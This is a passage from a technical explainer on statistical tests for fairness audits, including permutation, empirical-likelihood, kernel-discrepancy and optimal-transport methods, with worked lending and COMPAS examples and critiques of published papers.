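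That share, about 0.064, is the p-value. It is slightly higher than the 0.055 from the bell curve because a shuffle can change the gap only in steps of 0.4 points. The lender with 301 approvals in group A, which narrowly failed the earlier test, would pass this one with a p-value of about 0.055.

If the two groups have identical distributions, the real labels are equivalent to a random shuffle, so they will be among the most extreme 5% of shuffles no more than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the test exact because this holds for any statistic and any sample size.

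The guarantee requires the distributions to be identical, which is a stronger condition than most fairness criteria impose. DiCiccio and colleagues showed that it can fail when only the chosen metric is equal. This problem doesn't arise for approval rates, because the rate determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no decision. It can arise for error rates, because their denominators vary. The false negative rate, for example, is calculated only among people who merit the favourable decision, and the groups may contain different numbers of them.

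In their simulation, each group had 200 people. On average 80% of group A and 20% of group B merited a favourable decision, and the classifier wrongly turned down 10% of these people in each group. Equal opportunity therefore held exactly. A test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm in 5% of 10,000 simulated audits, but plain shuffling did so in 12.16%.

A rough calculation explains the excess. The real false negative rates rest on about 160 people in group A and 40 in group B, so the gap between them has a standard error of

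√(0.1 × 0.9/160 + 0.1 × 0.9/40) ≈ 5.3 points

Shuffling puts about 100 of the 200 deserving people in each group, which lowers the standard error of the gap from 5.3 points to 4.2. The shuffled gaps therefore vary too little, which gives a cut-off of about 8.3 points. A gap with a standard error of 5.3 points exceeds that cut-off by chance about 12% of the time.

Averages have the same problem. Chung and Romano (2013) explain in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that when two groups have equal means but may differ in other ways, plain shuffling is reliable in large samples only if the groups have the same size or the same variance. Suppose 900 borrowers in group A and 100 in group B pay the same interest rate on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point in group A and 3 points in group B. Plain shuffling at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 36% of the time.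 If the larger group had the larger spread, the test would almost never reject, so it would miss many real gaps. Chung and Romano add that the test can get the direction wrong, for example by declaring that group A pays more when it pays slightly less.

### Dividing by the standard error

Studentising fixes this problem by dividing the real gap, and the gap in each shuffle, by its own estimated standard error before comparing them. In the simulation, the real gap was divided by about 5.3 points and the shuffled gaps by about 4.2. Both results then followed nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and the false alarm rate was 4.86%. FairTest produced the false alarms described earlier because it left out this step.

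The studentised test is still exact when the distributions are identical, and when only the metric is equal, its false alarm rate approaches α as the samples grow. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) extends the approach and finds no first-order loss of power compared with the usual large-sample tests. The main drawback for the auditor is the extra computing time.

The studentised test is only guaranteed to have the right error rate as the samples grow. Chung and Romano tested for a difference in medians, at the 5% level, between two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 101 observations in each group, plain shuffling rejected 23.1% of the time and the studentised version 6.2%. With 13 in one group and 21 in the other, studentising only lowered the rejection rate from 15.2% to 14.6%.

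A simpler option for equal opportunity, described by DiCiccio and colleagues, is to shuffle the labels separately among people who merit the favourable decision and people who don't. If the auditor needs only the false negative rate, shuffling among those who merit the decision is enough. This keeps the 160 and the 40 fixed. Because each of those people gets a yes or a no, equal rates mean identical distributions, so plain shuffling is exact again.

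Studentising also doesn't enable a statistic to detect an effect it doesn't measure. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated another model whose errors depended on the sensitive attribute but were uncorrelated with it. The studentised correlation test rejected in 5.01% of cases, about as often as it would have with no dependence.

### Reweighting the data

Empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988, starts from a different question: how much would the auditor have to distort the data to make the gap equal some hypothesised value? Each of the n people in the record begins with a weight of 1/n. The auditor then looks for new weights w_i, as close as possible to the old ones, that produce the hypothesised gap ε. The test statistic measures the change:

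ℓ(ε) = −2 × the largest possible value of Σ log(n w_i)

The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and give a weighted gap of ε. If the observed gap equals ε, every w_i is 1/n and ℓ is zero. The further the weights have to move from 1/n, the larger ℓ becomes.

For the lender with ε = 0, the least disruptive way to equalise the approval rates is to bring both to 57%. In group A, each approved applicant then has a weight of 0.95 and each rejected applicant a weight of 1.075. In group B, the weights are 1.056 for approved applicants and 0.935 for rejected ones. The statistic is 3.67.

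Owen proved that if ε is the true gap, ℓ(ε) approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. When m gaps are tested together, the limiting distribution has m degrees of freedom. For one gap the 5% cut-off is 3.84, or 1.96², so 3.67 is just below it, with a p-value of 0.055. The 95% confidence interval contains every ε for which ℓ(ε) is at most 3.84.

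Empirical likelihood gives the same result here as the ordinary z test, since 1.92² is 3.69. It offers little improvement for yes-or-no decisions in groups of 500. It is more useful for averages of skewed quantities, such as loan amounts, where a few people have very large values. The z test puts a symmetric interval around the observed gap, whereas the empirical likelihood interval can extend further in the direction of the skew.

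Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, applied the method to fairness audits. They compare a group's average outcome with a target θ, which may be a fixed number, the population average or another group's average. If M_i is the outcome for person i, the condition on the weights is

Σ w_i g_i = 0, where g_i = M_i − θ − ε for members of the group and 0 for everyone else

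and the best weights have the form w_i = 1/(n(1 + λg_i)), with λ chosen so that the condition holds. A constrained version tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance.

They compared empirical likelihood mainly with the bootstrap, which estimates how much the gap varies by drawing new samples from the original data with replacement. They simulated a model's squared prediction errors in 2, 5 or 10 groups, with 2,000 to 8,000 records and a known target, and counted how often a 95% confidence region contained the true values. The rate was between 93.7% and 95.5% for empirical likelihood and between 89.4% and 93.3% for the bootstrap. When they tested a single average with skewed errors, the t-test (essentially the z test with an adjustment for small samples) was noticeably inaccurate in small and moderate samples but agreed with empirical likelihood in large ones.

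The speedup of "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract comes from a variant that measures the change in the weights by squared distance. With 10 groups and 4,000 records, the simulation took about two seconds with this variant, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and 50 minutes with the bootstrap. With 10 groups and 400 records, empirical likelihood was slower than the bootstrap, at 5.5 minutes against 4.1. For a single group, the variant's statistic is the squared average of the g_i divided by the squared standard error of that average, which makes it a z test. The variant was less accurate with many groups; with 10 groups and 2,000 records, its regions contained the truth about 91% of the time, less often than the bootstrap's.

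### When the target is itself an estimate

A more serious problem arises when the target θ is unknown. Replacing it with an estimate generally changes the chi-squared limit, although Tang and colleagues state that it does not. The error in the estimated target shrinks no faster than the error in the group's own average, so it never becomes negligible. Hjort, McKeague and Van Keilegom (2009), in *Extending the scope of empirical likelihood*, had already shown that with estimated quantities the limit is generally a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which for one group is a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant.

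The constant matters in Tang and colleagues' example from COMPAS, the reoffending score. They tested predictive parity by comparing the reoffending rates of Black and White defendants who had scored 5 or more. They reported a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points for the difference and concluded that it was statistically significant.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides the counts needed to check this. Of the defendants with such scores, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63.0%) and 505 of 854 White defendants (59.1%) reoffended. Treating the White rate as a known number gives almost exactly the published interval. But that rate is the less certain of the two because it comes from only 854 people. Including the uncertainty in both rates gives an ordinary interval from just below zero to 7.7 percentage points and a p-value of about 0.052.

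Here the constant is about 3.6, so a test that ignored it would raise a false alarm about 30% of the time instead of 5% if the two rates were equal. Empirical likelihood can correctly compare the rates if the auditor reweights both groups, as in the lender example, or estimates the constant. The problem did not appear in the simulations because their target was known.

### Choosing a method

For yes-or-no decisions with a few hundred people in each group and rates well away from 0% and 100%, the standardised difference is usually the best choice. It takes one line of arithmetic, and more complex methods give nearly the same p-value. With a few dozen people, a permutation test is safer because it doesn't rely on a bell curve. If the auditor needs a ratio from a sample that small, the log scale is better, although the logarithm can't be computed when a group has no approvals. Bayesian intervals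 can also be used for very small groups.

For averages of skewed quantities, both empirical likelihood and the studentised permutation test are reasonable. Tang and colleagues' objection that permutation tests require identical distributions across groups applies only to plain shuffling. Empirical likelihood gives a confidence interval directly, which is often more useful than a p-value, but it requires some care about whether the target is known and becomes slow as the number of groups grows.

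Some metrics are not averages over individuals. One is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Here DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the studentised permutation test, with a bootstrap estimate of the standard error when no convenient formula exists. They advise against using the bootstrap alone: in their false negative example, the simplest version raised false alarms 10.78% of the time. (Anyone coding the test from the paper should note that the printed algorithm counts the shuffles below the real statistic. A p-value needs the share at or above it.)

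With 1,000 shuffles and 1,000 bootstrap samples for each, the auditor has to compute the metric about a million times. DiCiccio and colleagues cut this to about 2,000 by bootstrapping only the real data and dividing all the shuffled gaps by their common standard deviation. The results are about the same in large samples, but the test is no longer exact, because exactness requires the same formula for the real data and every shuffle. Exactness matters most in small samples, where the full calculation also takes the least computation.

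## Test statistics for whole distributions

The statistics so far compare one number per group, such as an approval rate or an average interest rate. Two groups can share that number and still fare very differently. Suppose the lender's system gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so there is no difference for a test on the averages to detect, however large the sample. But if the lender approves scores of 0.7 and above, it approves nobody in group A and half of group B. With a cut-off of 0.4, it approves everyone in group A and still half of group B.

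Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, divide fairness criteria for numerical predictions into those that compare averages and those that compare whole distributions. A criterion on whole distributions may require them to be identical, or only to lie within a tolerance ε of each other. To apply a tolerance, the auditor needs a measure of distance, and which differences count as large depends on the measure.

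### The largest gap at any cut-off

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance starts from the share of each group that scores at or below some value t, written F_A(t) and F_B(t). It is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|

In the example, half of group B and nobody in group A scores t or less for any t from 0.2 up to 0.5. For t from 0.5 up to 0.8, half of group B and everyone in group A scores t or less. The two groups' proportions differ by 0.5 in both ranges and are equal elsewhere, so the distance is 0.5.

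If the lender approves everyone who scores above t, the approval rate is 1 − F(t), so D is the largest gap in approval rates that any single cut-off could produce. An auditor who doesn't know where the lender will put its cut-off, or who expects it to move, can therefore set a tolerance on D in percentage points.

Allowing for every possible cut-off makes the test less sensitive at any one of them. With 500 people per group and few tied scores, D has to exceed about 0.086, or 8.6 points, before the auditor can reject identical distributions at the 5% level. With approval rates like the lender's, a z test at one cut-off fixed in advance would reject at a gap of about 6.1 points. When many applicants share the same score, the standard critical value for D is too high, but the auditor can get an exact test of identical distributions by shuffling the group labels.

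D ignores how far apart the scores are. If everyone in group A scored 0.50 and everyone in group B scored 0.51, D would be 1, its maximum. That is right for a lender with a cut-off of 0.505 but very misleading for one that uses the score to set interest rates. D also requires outputs that can be put in order, so it suits a credit score but not a written reply.

### Comparing similarities

The kernel discrepancy, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), takes account of how far apart the outputs are. It works for any outputs between which the auditor can define a similarity, including texts and images. The function that gives the similarity is called the kernel. For numbers, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

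k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2γ²))

The similarity of two outputs is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The bandwidth γ controls how fast it falls. With γ = 0.3, scores that are 0.3 apart have a similarity of exp(−0.5), or 0.607, and scores that are 0.6 apart have a similarity of exp(−2), or 0.135.

The calculation for the example needs three averages:

1. Two people drawn at random from group A always have the same score, so their average similarity is 1.
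2. Two people drawn from group B have the same score half the time and are 0.6 apart the other half. Their average similarity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135 ≈ 0.568.
3. One person from each group are always 0.3 apart, so their average similarity is 0.607.

The squared discrepancy adds the two averages within groups and subtracts twice the average between groups:

MMD² = 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355

If the groups had identical distributions, it would make no difference which group each person came from, so the three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero. With the Gaussian kernel and others that statisticians call characteristic, MMD² is zero only when the distributions are identical.

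The name comes from an equivalent definition. It compares the average of some function of the score under each distribution, choosing the function, from a large class of smooth ones, that makes the difference between the averages as big as possible. In the example, a function that is high near 0.5 and low near 0.2 and 0.8 would expose the difference that the average score hides.

To test whether the distributions are identical, the auditor computes the same averages over all pairs of different people in the sample. The auditor then gets the p-value by shuffling the group labels, which requires computing the similarities only once.

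### CF-CLOT

Researchers had already compared output distributions by eye after changing an attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) used a causal model to generate data with students' race or sex changed, then plotted models' predictions of the students' first-year grades before and after the change. For a fair model, the two curves should coincide exactly. They nearly did when sex was changed, but not when race was changed. This was true even of a model that never saw either attribute, though its curves were closer together.

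Fu and colleagues replaced the plot with a test, which they call CF-CLOT, and asked only that the curves be close. The auditor runs a model on m cases as recorded and then again with the sensitive attribute changed. The null hypothesis is that the two output distributions, P and P′, are within ε of each other, so unfairness is what has to be proved. The distance is a rescaled kernel discrepancy:

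N-TE = MMD²(P, P′)/(4K − S − S′)

S is the average similarity between two outputs from P, S′ is the same for P′, and K is the kernel's largest value, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. N-TE always lies between 0 and 1. If the scores in the example came from the same applications, entered first as group A and then as group B, it would be

0.355/(4 − 1 − 0.568) ≈ 0.146

The test rejects when the value computed from the sample exceeds

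τ = ε + 1.645 × σ/√m

for a significance level of 5%. Here σ/√m is the estimated standard error of the statistic, so the second term is an allowance for sampling error.

This allowance can be generous in small samples. Suppose a model approves 30 of 40 applications when the entry is A and only 10 when it is B. Half the applicants lose their approval when the entry changes from A to B, and nobody gains one. With a kernel that gives "yes" and "no" a similarity of zero, N-TE is about 0.176. The threshold for ε = 0.1 is about 0.195, so the model still passes.

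When ε is above zero, the auditor can't use shuffling to set the threshold. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* that shuffling simulates identical distributions, whereas this null hypothesis allows them to differ. When ε is zero, resampling methods do work, but the formula for τ fails because the statistic no longer follows the bell curve that the formula assumes. Fu and colleagues use a version of the bootstrap in this case.

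The choice of ε is meant to reflect how much inequality is acceptable in a given setting. Fu and colleagues propose ε = 0 for extremely sensitive matters such as racial bias, up to 0.1 for gender bias and more than 0.1 for age bias. They ran their experiments at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They call ε the "fairness confidence", an unfortunate name because ε is a tolerance and is unrelated to the confidence level. Raising ε makes the test more lenient.

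### What the experiments found

The experiments covered five datasets. Three were tables, one each on students' mathematics results, obesity levels and university dropouts, with sensitive attributes such as sex, age and parents' occupations. Fu and colleagues trained three types of neural network on each. The fourth dataset had 29,672 photographs of faces labelled with emotions, and the fifth had records of 32,581 borrowers.

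For every dataset, they trained one model on all the attributes, one without any sensitive attributes, and three more, one per tolerance, that left out only the attributes CF-CLOT had flagged at that tolerance. They compared the models' accuracy and their unfairness, measured by differences in prediction performance. On the three tables, the models for ε = 0 and ε = 0.1 were fairer but less accurate, much like the model without sensitive attributes. The model for ε = 0.3 performed like the one trained on all the attributes, except on the obesity data. On the faces and the borrowers, all three tolerances gave different results, and the strictest gave the fairest model. CF-CLOT did slightly worse than IFair, an existing method that first builds a causal model of the data.

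These results are weak evidence that the test works. Fu and colleagues conclude from the tables that CF-CLOT identified the unfair attributes, because removing the flagged ones had the same effect as removing all the sensitive ones. But a test that flagged everything regardless of the data would have produced the same match. To rule that out, they would have needed to run the test on models known to be within the tolerance and count how often it wrongly rejected them. They present the results almost entirely as figures, with no table of N-TE values or rejection rates.

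Another problem with the experiment on faces is that it treats four emotions (disgust, fear, sadness and anger) as the sensitive attributes. Emotion is what the model is supposed to recognise, so it isn't a separate input that an auditor could change while leaving the rest of the photograph alone. The experiment tested whether the model recognises some expressions less accurately than others. Such a difference is worth knowing about, but it isn't discrimination against a group of people.

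Even for ordinary attributes, the change that Fu and colleagues describe usually deletes the attribute or replaces it with noise, rather than swapping one group for the other. Suppose a model approves 80% of men, 40% of women and 60% of applicants whose sex it doesn't know. If half the applicants are men, the overall approval rate is 60% with or without the attribute. The gains and losses cancel, so N-TE doesn't detect the 40-point gap. Entering everyone as male and then as female would reveal it.

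Two details in the paper also matter for implementing the method. The paper first defines ε as a limit on the unsquared discrepancy, which is 0.60 in the opening example, and later as a limit on N-TE, which is 0.146. The last step of the printed algorithm rejects when few of the bootstrap values exceed the threshold, but a perfectly fair model would produce few such values. The rule in the text, to reject when the statistic exceeds τ, has the correct direction.

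### What a tolerance of 0.1 allows

Because N-TE runs from 0 to 1, Fu and colleagues interpret it as a degree of difference, and a tolerance of 0.1 sounds like a tenth of something. But the value means nothing until the auditor has fixed the kernel. Applying their formula to the opening example at three bandwidths gives:

| Bandwidth | Similarity of scores 0.2 and 0.5 | N-TE | With ε = 0.1 | With ε = 0.3 |
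|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.003 | within tolerance | within tolerance |
| 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.146 | beyond tolerance | within tolerance |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.591 | beyond tolerance | beyond tolerance |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every row. At a bandwidth of 1, scores of 0.2 and 0.5 count as nearly identical, and at 0.1 they count as almost unrelated. An auditor who picked ε = 0.1 could therefore reach either verdict by changing the bandwidth, a setting most readers of the audit would never notice. Fu and colleagues require a characteristic kernel but don't specify which kernel or bandwidth they used, so nobody can translate their three tolerances into differences in a model's output.

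A popular default is to set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of outputs, which is 0.3 in the example. This is a drawback when setting a tolerance, because the bandwidth then changes with the data. Suppose the scores were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The median distance would shrink to 0.01 and N-TE would again be 0.146, even though no two applicants' scores would differ by more than 0.02. Zhou and colleagues consider it essential to use one fixed kernel for every pair of distributions a test compares.

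The bandwidth also affects power. In one of their simulations, with 150 observations per sample, the test had a power of 52% when the bandwidth was set to the median distance, 92% at three tenths of that distance and 8% at twice that distance. They describe how best to choose a kernel for this type of test as an open question.

For yes-or-no decisions the bandwidth matters less, but a tolerance of 0.1 is still extremely loose. N-TE is largest when "yes" and "no" have a similarity of zero. Even then, these are the values for some pairs of approval rates:

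| Approval rates | Gap | N-TE at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 5 points | 0.0017 |
| 60% and 54% | 6 points | 0.0024 |
| 68% and 32% | 36 points | 0.090 |
| 80% and 20% | 60 points | 0.27 |

A model that approved 68% of applications when they read A and 32% when they read B would satisfy ε = 0.1, and one that approved 80% and 20% would satisfy ε = 0.3. The values are small mainly because MMD² squares the gap between the two rates. Fu and colleagues justify having a tolerance at all by noting that a 5-point difference between the sexes in recruitment may be acceptable. The tolerance that matches this example is about 0.0017, roughly 60 times smaller than 0.1.

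Zhou and colleagues have a better way of choosing ε. They compute the statistic for a reference pair of distributions whose difference is acceptable and use the result as the tolerance. If no such pair exists, they suggest creating one by adding small disturbances to the data until the difference stops being negligible. For example, an auditor of credit scores might decide that moving everyone from 0.50 to 0.52 would be harmless, which gives ε ≈ 0.002 at a bandwidth of 0.3. Outsiders would still find this value hard to interpret, but a lender and a regulator can debate whether the difference in the reference pair is acceptable.

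### Does the rescaling help?

N-TE applies a statistic called NAMMD (norm-adaptive MMD). Fu and colleagues took it from an anonymous conference submission, and Zhou and colleagues published the work on it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Zhou's group had noticed that some pairs of distributions are easier to tell apart than others with the same MMD. In one experiment, they held MMD² at 0.005 and made the distributions more concentrated, so that two draws from the same distribution became more alike. With 50 observations from each distribution, the p-values fell. Dividing by 4K − S − S′ gives concentrated pairs a higher value, in line with the lower p-values.

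NAMMD performs well as a test statistic. On five benchmark datasets, its average power was between 95% and 98%, depending on the tolerance, compared with 92% to 97% for plain MMD. It rejected true null hypotheses about 5% of the time, the intended rate. The theorem that favours NAMMD over MMD depends on a condition about how concentrated the distributions are, and Zhou and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that NAMMD is always better.

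It is less clear that fairness audits need the rescaling, because a difference that is easier to detect isn't necessarily worse. For yes-or-no decisions, MMD² is the same whether the approval rates are 0% and 10% or 45% and 55%. NAMMD is larger for the first pair (0.0092 against 0.0067, with the most sensitive kernel). Many people would agree with that ranking, since a group that never gets approved has a special grievance. But the formula produces it because rates near zero vary less from sample to sample, and an auditor who wants to give extra weight to total exclusion should decide that openly.

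### How far the data would have to move

The Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the opening example, everyone in group B has to move by 0.3 to reach group A's score, so the distance is 0.3. Unlike MMD, it is in the units of the score and needs no bandwidth.

The main fairness tests based on optimal transport keep the model fixed and look for the smallest change to the applicants' data that would make the model count as fair. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach. An applicant's income or debts may change, but their group and true outcome must stay the same. The test statistic is the number of applicants times the smallest average squared distance that the data must move for the model to count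 as fair. Even when the model is fair, the data will usually need a small change because the sample is rarely perfectly balanced. The test therefore rejects fairness only when the statistic is large compared with a chi-squared distribution multiplied by a constant that the auditor estimates from the data.

Taskesen and colleagues' version works only for logistic classifiers, which turn a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability. It also replaces equal opportunity with the requirement that people who merit the favourable decision have the same average predicted probability in both groups. They needed this substitute because a decision jumps from no to yes at the cut-off, which makes the statistic hard to compute and its distribution hard to derive.

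Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, removed both restrictions. A decision changes only when an applicant crosses the boundary between rejection and approval, so the auditor only needs to know how far each applicant is from that boundary. Finding the set of crossings that requires the least total movement is then a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. To close the lender's 6-point gap, the auditor could move the 30 rejected applicants in group B who came closest to approval, or move some approved applicants in group A the other way if that required less movement. The method works for any classifier that gives yes-or-no decisions, and it can test several equalities at once, such as equal error rates of both types across more than two groups. Si and colleagues also extended it to a null hypothesis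 with a tolerance.

In October 2025, Li and colleagues extended the approach to regression models, which predict a number rather than a category. They focus on criteria about averages, such as equal average predictions in both groups. The opening example already satisfies that criterion, so nothing has to move and the statistic is zero. Using a distance between whole distributions doesn't help detect other differences between the groups if the definition of fairness refers only to averages.

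For a linear model, their formula for the statistic simplifies to

T = s_A × s_B × (gap in average predictions)²/‖ρ‖²

where s_A and s_B are the groups' shares of the data and ‖ρ‖² is the sum of the model's squared weights. To get a p-value, the auditor multiplies T by the sample size and divides by the constant from their theorem. The shares and weights then cancel, and what remains is the squared gap divided by its squared standard error. This is z², so in large samples the test gives the same answer as an ordinary z test on the average predictions. (Their shortcut for the constant, as printed, uses the average squared prediction where it should use the variance. With predictions that average 12 and have a standard deviation of 2, that would make z about six times too small.)

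Li and colleagues compared their test with a permutation test in simulations of this linear case. Their test had more power in samples of more than 90 and reached full power sooner when the gap was large, while the permutation test did slightly better on small gaps. Their test also had higher specificity, the share of fair models that a test passes, at almost every significance level. A test at the 5% level should pass 95% of models with exactly zero disparity. If the permutation test already did so, the higher specificity that Li and colleagues count as an advantage means only that their test rejected fair models less often than its stated level, and an auditor could get the same effect by lowering α.

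Their first case study used data on 649 Portuguese secondary school students, with grades from 0 to 20. Six models predicted the final grade without seeing the student's gender or earlier grades. For mathematics, none of the six had a significant gap between the predicted grades for girls and boys. For Portuguese, all six did. Five predicted grades that were 0.25 to 0.38 points higher for girls, and the sixth predicted grades 0.07 points lower for girls, with a p-value of 0.01. That last gap could hardly matter on a 20-point scale, but the null hypothesis was a gap of exactly zero, so even a small gap could be significant. The criterion also doesn't take account of the grades that the girls and boys actually got.

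The second case study used house prices in 506 areas around Boston. A linear model predicted significantly different prices for areas with high and low air pollution. Li and colleagues then used the optimal set of moves to explain the difference, and ranked the features by how much they contributed. The share of "lower status" residents contributed most, followed by distance to employment centres, a location on the Charles River and access to highways.

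Taskesen, Si, Li and their colleagues all present such explanations as a major benefit of optimal transport. In a linear model, though, changing a prediction with the least movement means shifting each feature in proportion to its weight, by the same amount for every area in a group. Each feature's contribution is then proportional to its squared weight. The ranking shows which features the model is most sensitive to, but not how the polluted areas differ from the clean ones. A feature with the same distribution in both would rank first if it had the largest weight, and measuring it in different units could lower its rank.

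## Setting a tolerance and testing whether a gap exceeds it

In the study of Portuguese students, a model failed over a gap of 0.07 points on a 20-point grading scale because the null hypothesis was a gap of exactly zero. Two groups almost never have exactly equal outcomes, so whether a test rejects that hypothesis depends largely on how much data the auditor has. If a lender's approval rates are near 57% and the true disparity between groups is half a percentage point, a zero-gap test at the 5% level would reject about 8% of the time with 5,000 applicants per group, 62% with 100,000 and practically always with a million. Raghavan and Kim warn that a bias that small may not justify legal action.

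The remedy is to decide in advance how large a disparity is acceptable. If ε is that tolerance, and the auditor is concerned about disparities against group B, the null hypothesis becomes

disparity ≤ ε

and rejecting it means that the data establish a violation. The test statistic hardly changes. The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the observed gap before dividing by the standard error:

z = (observed gap − ε)/standard error

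Take the larger record, with 5,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 54%. The standard error is 0.99 points. Against a tolerance of zero, z was about 6.1 and the p-value roughly one in a billion. With a tolerance of 5 points,

z = (6 − 5)/0.99 ≈ 1.0

The one-sided p-value is about 0.16, so the auditor can't declare a violation. The same data firmly rule out a disparity of zero but don't settle whether the disparity exceeds 5 points.

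The lender's observed gap is above the tolerance, and the data are compatible with a disparity of 7 points as well as one of 4.5, so this result doesn't show that the disparity is acceptable. To show that, the lender would need an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite null hypothesis.

With enough data, the test will now detect a violation if the true disparity is 6 points, although the auditor would need about 30,000 applicants per group for 80% power. More data also makes a false alarm less likely if the true disparity is 4 points.

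### Why the test is set at the boundary

Acceptable disparities range up to the tolerance, ε, of 5 points, and the probability of a false alarm differs among them. A lender at exactly 5 points is acceptable, but it will produce large observed gaps more often than a lender at 3 points or at zero. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5% for every acceptable disparity, the auditor has to set the cut-off for the worst case, a disparity of exactly ε.

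The test therefore rejects when z exceeds 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. For the lender with 5,000 applicants per group, that requires an observed gap above 6.6 points. These are the chances of declaring a violation at a tolerance of 5 points:

| True disparity | 500 applicants per group | 5,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | under 0.1% | practically 0% |
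| 3 points | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 points | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 5% | 5% |
| 6 points | 9% | 26% |
| 8 points | 25% | 92% |
| 10 points | 48% | over 99.9% |

Only the row for 5 points stays the same as the sample grows. For smaller gaps, the false alarm rate falls toward zero, and for larger gaps, the test detects a growing share of the violations.

Suppose the auditor instead calculated the cut-off for a true gap of 3 points, because most acceptable lenders are well inside the tolerance. With 5,000 applicants per group, the test would then wrongly flag a lender with a true gap of exactly 5 points about 65% of the time. Many fairness dashboards only check whether the observed gap exceeds 5 points. That check wrongly flags a lender at the boundary half the time, and collecting more data doesn't lower that rate.

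This protection leaves the test with low power to detect disparities just beyond the tolerance. With 500 applicants per group, it misses an 8-point disparity three times out of four.

### Constrained empirical likelihood

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) extends the empirical-likelihood test to a null hypothesis of this kind. Empirical likelihood measures how far the auditor would have to reweight the records to produce a hypothesised gap. L(d) is the largest possible product of weights that produce a gap of d. It is highest when d equals the observed gap, because the weights can then stay equal, and it falls as d moves away in either direction.

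The constrained test compares the best fit among acceptable disparities with the best fit among all disparities in the direction of concern, which the auditor has to name beforehand:

T = −2 log [max L(d) for 0 ≤ d ≤ ε / max L(d) for d ≥ 0]

If the observed gap is within the tolerance, the two maxima are equal and T is zero. T is also zero if the observed gap is negative, because d = 0 is then the best fit in both ranges. If the observed gap exceeds ε, the best fit within the tolerance is d = ε, and T measures how much worse that fit is than the best fit without the tolerance limit.

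Suppose the true disparity is exactly ε. In large samples the observed gap falls below ε half the time, which makes T zero. The other half of the time T behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. Its distribution is therefore half a spike at zero and half a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom:

½χ²₀ + ½χ²₁

The spike makes the p-value for a positive T half the usual chi-squared probability. The cut-off at the 5% level is therefore 2.71, which a chi-squared variable exceeds 10% of the time. Tang and colleagues proved that when the disparity is strictly inside the tolerance, the probability of a false alarm goes to zero as the sample grows.

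For the lender with 5,000 applicants per group, T is about 1.02 and the p-value is 0.16, the same as before. The results match because T is nearly z² when the sample is large, and the cutoff of 2.71 is 1.645². Like the earlier empirical-likelihood test, the constrained test helps most when the quantity is skewed and the sample is small. Tang and colleagues simulated samples of 30 to 1,000 observations with a tolerance of 0.25. When the data were strongly skewed to the right, the one-sided t-test lost power in samples of 30 and 100, and the constrained test detected more of the violations. A high average in such a sample usually comes from a few very large values, which also inflate the standard error and make the t-statistic too small.

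The test also gives a lower confidence bound, the smallest tolerance at which the data would not establish a violation. For yes-or-no decisions in large samples it is close to

observed gap − 1.645 × standard error

at a confidence level of 95%. That is 4.4 points for the lender with 5,000 applicants per group and 0.9 points with 500. The auditor declares a violation if the bound exceeds ε. A bound between zero and ε supports a real disparity without showing that it is too large.

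Publishing the bound is more useful than publishing the verdict, because readers can apply their own tolerances. On the larger record, the bound is evidence of a violation for a reader who accepts a gap of 4 points, but not for one who accepts 5. In 95% of samples the bound lies below the true disparity, and then every violation it implies is real, whatever the tolerance. Choosing ε after seeing the bound therefore doesn't add false alarms, but it does let people pick a tolerance that gives the verdict they want, which is the main reason to fix ε early.

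The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early screening, which accept more false alarms near the boundary.

### The result for COMPAS

Tang and colleagues used the constrained test to check whether COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, violates predictive parity. They counted a score of 5 or more as high-risk and defined the gap as the reoffending rate among Black defendants rated high-risk minus the rate among White defendants rated high-risk. The lower bound on the gap was 2.51 percentage points at a 90% confidence level, so they certified a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points.

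The gap is positive because the high-risk rating came true more often for Black defendants (63.0%) than for White defendants (59.1%). The rating was therefore less reliable for White defendants, since 41% of those rated high-risk did not go on to reoffend, compared with 37% of Black defendants with the same rating. ProPublica's complaint was about error rates, so the certified "violation" does not support it. Tang and colleagues take the result as support for one claim by the score's maker, that a high-risk rating is no less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones.

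The failure to certify a violation at a tolerance of 3 points also does not show that the gap is smaller than 3 points. The observed gap was 3.8 points.

Tang and colleagues give the sample size as 2,174 defendants of both races, but that is the number of Black defendants alone. As in their earlier COMPAS interval, they treat the White rate as known. With that rate fixed at 59.1%, the standard error of the gap is 1.04 points, and a simple calculation reproduces the published bound:

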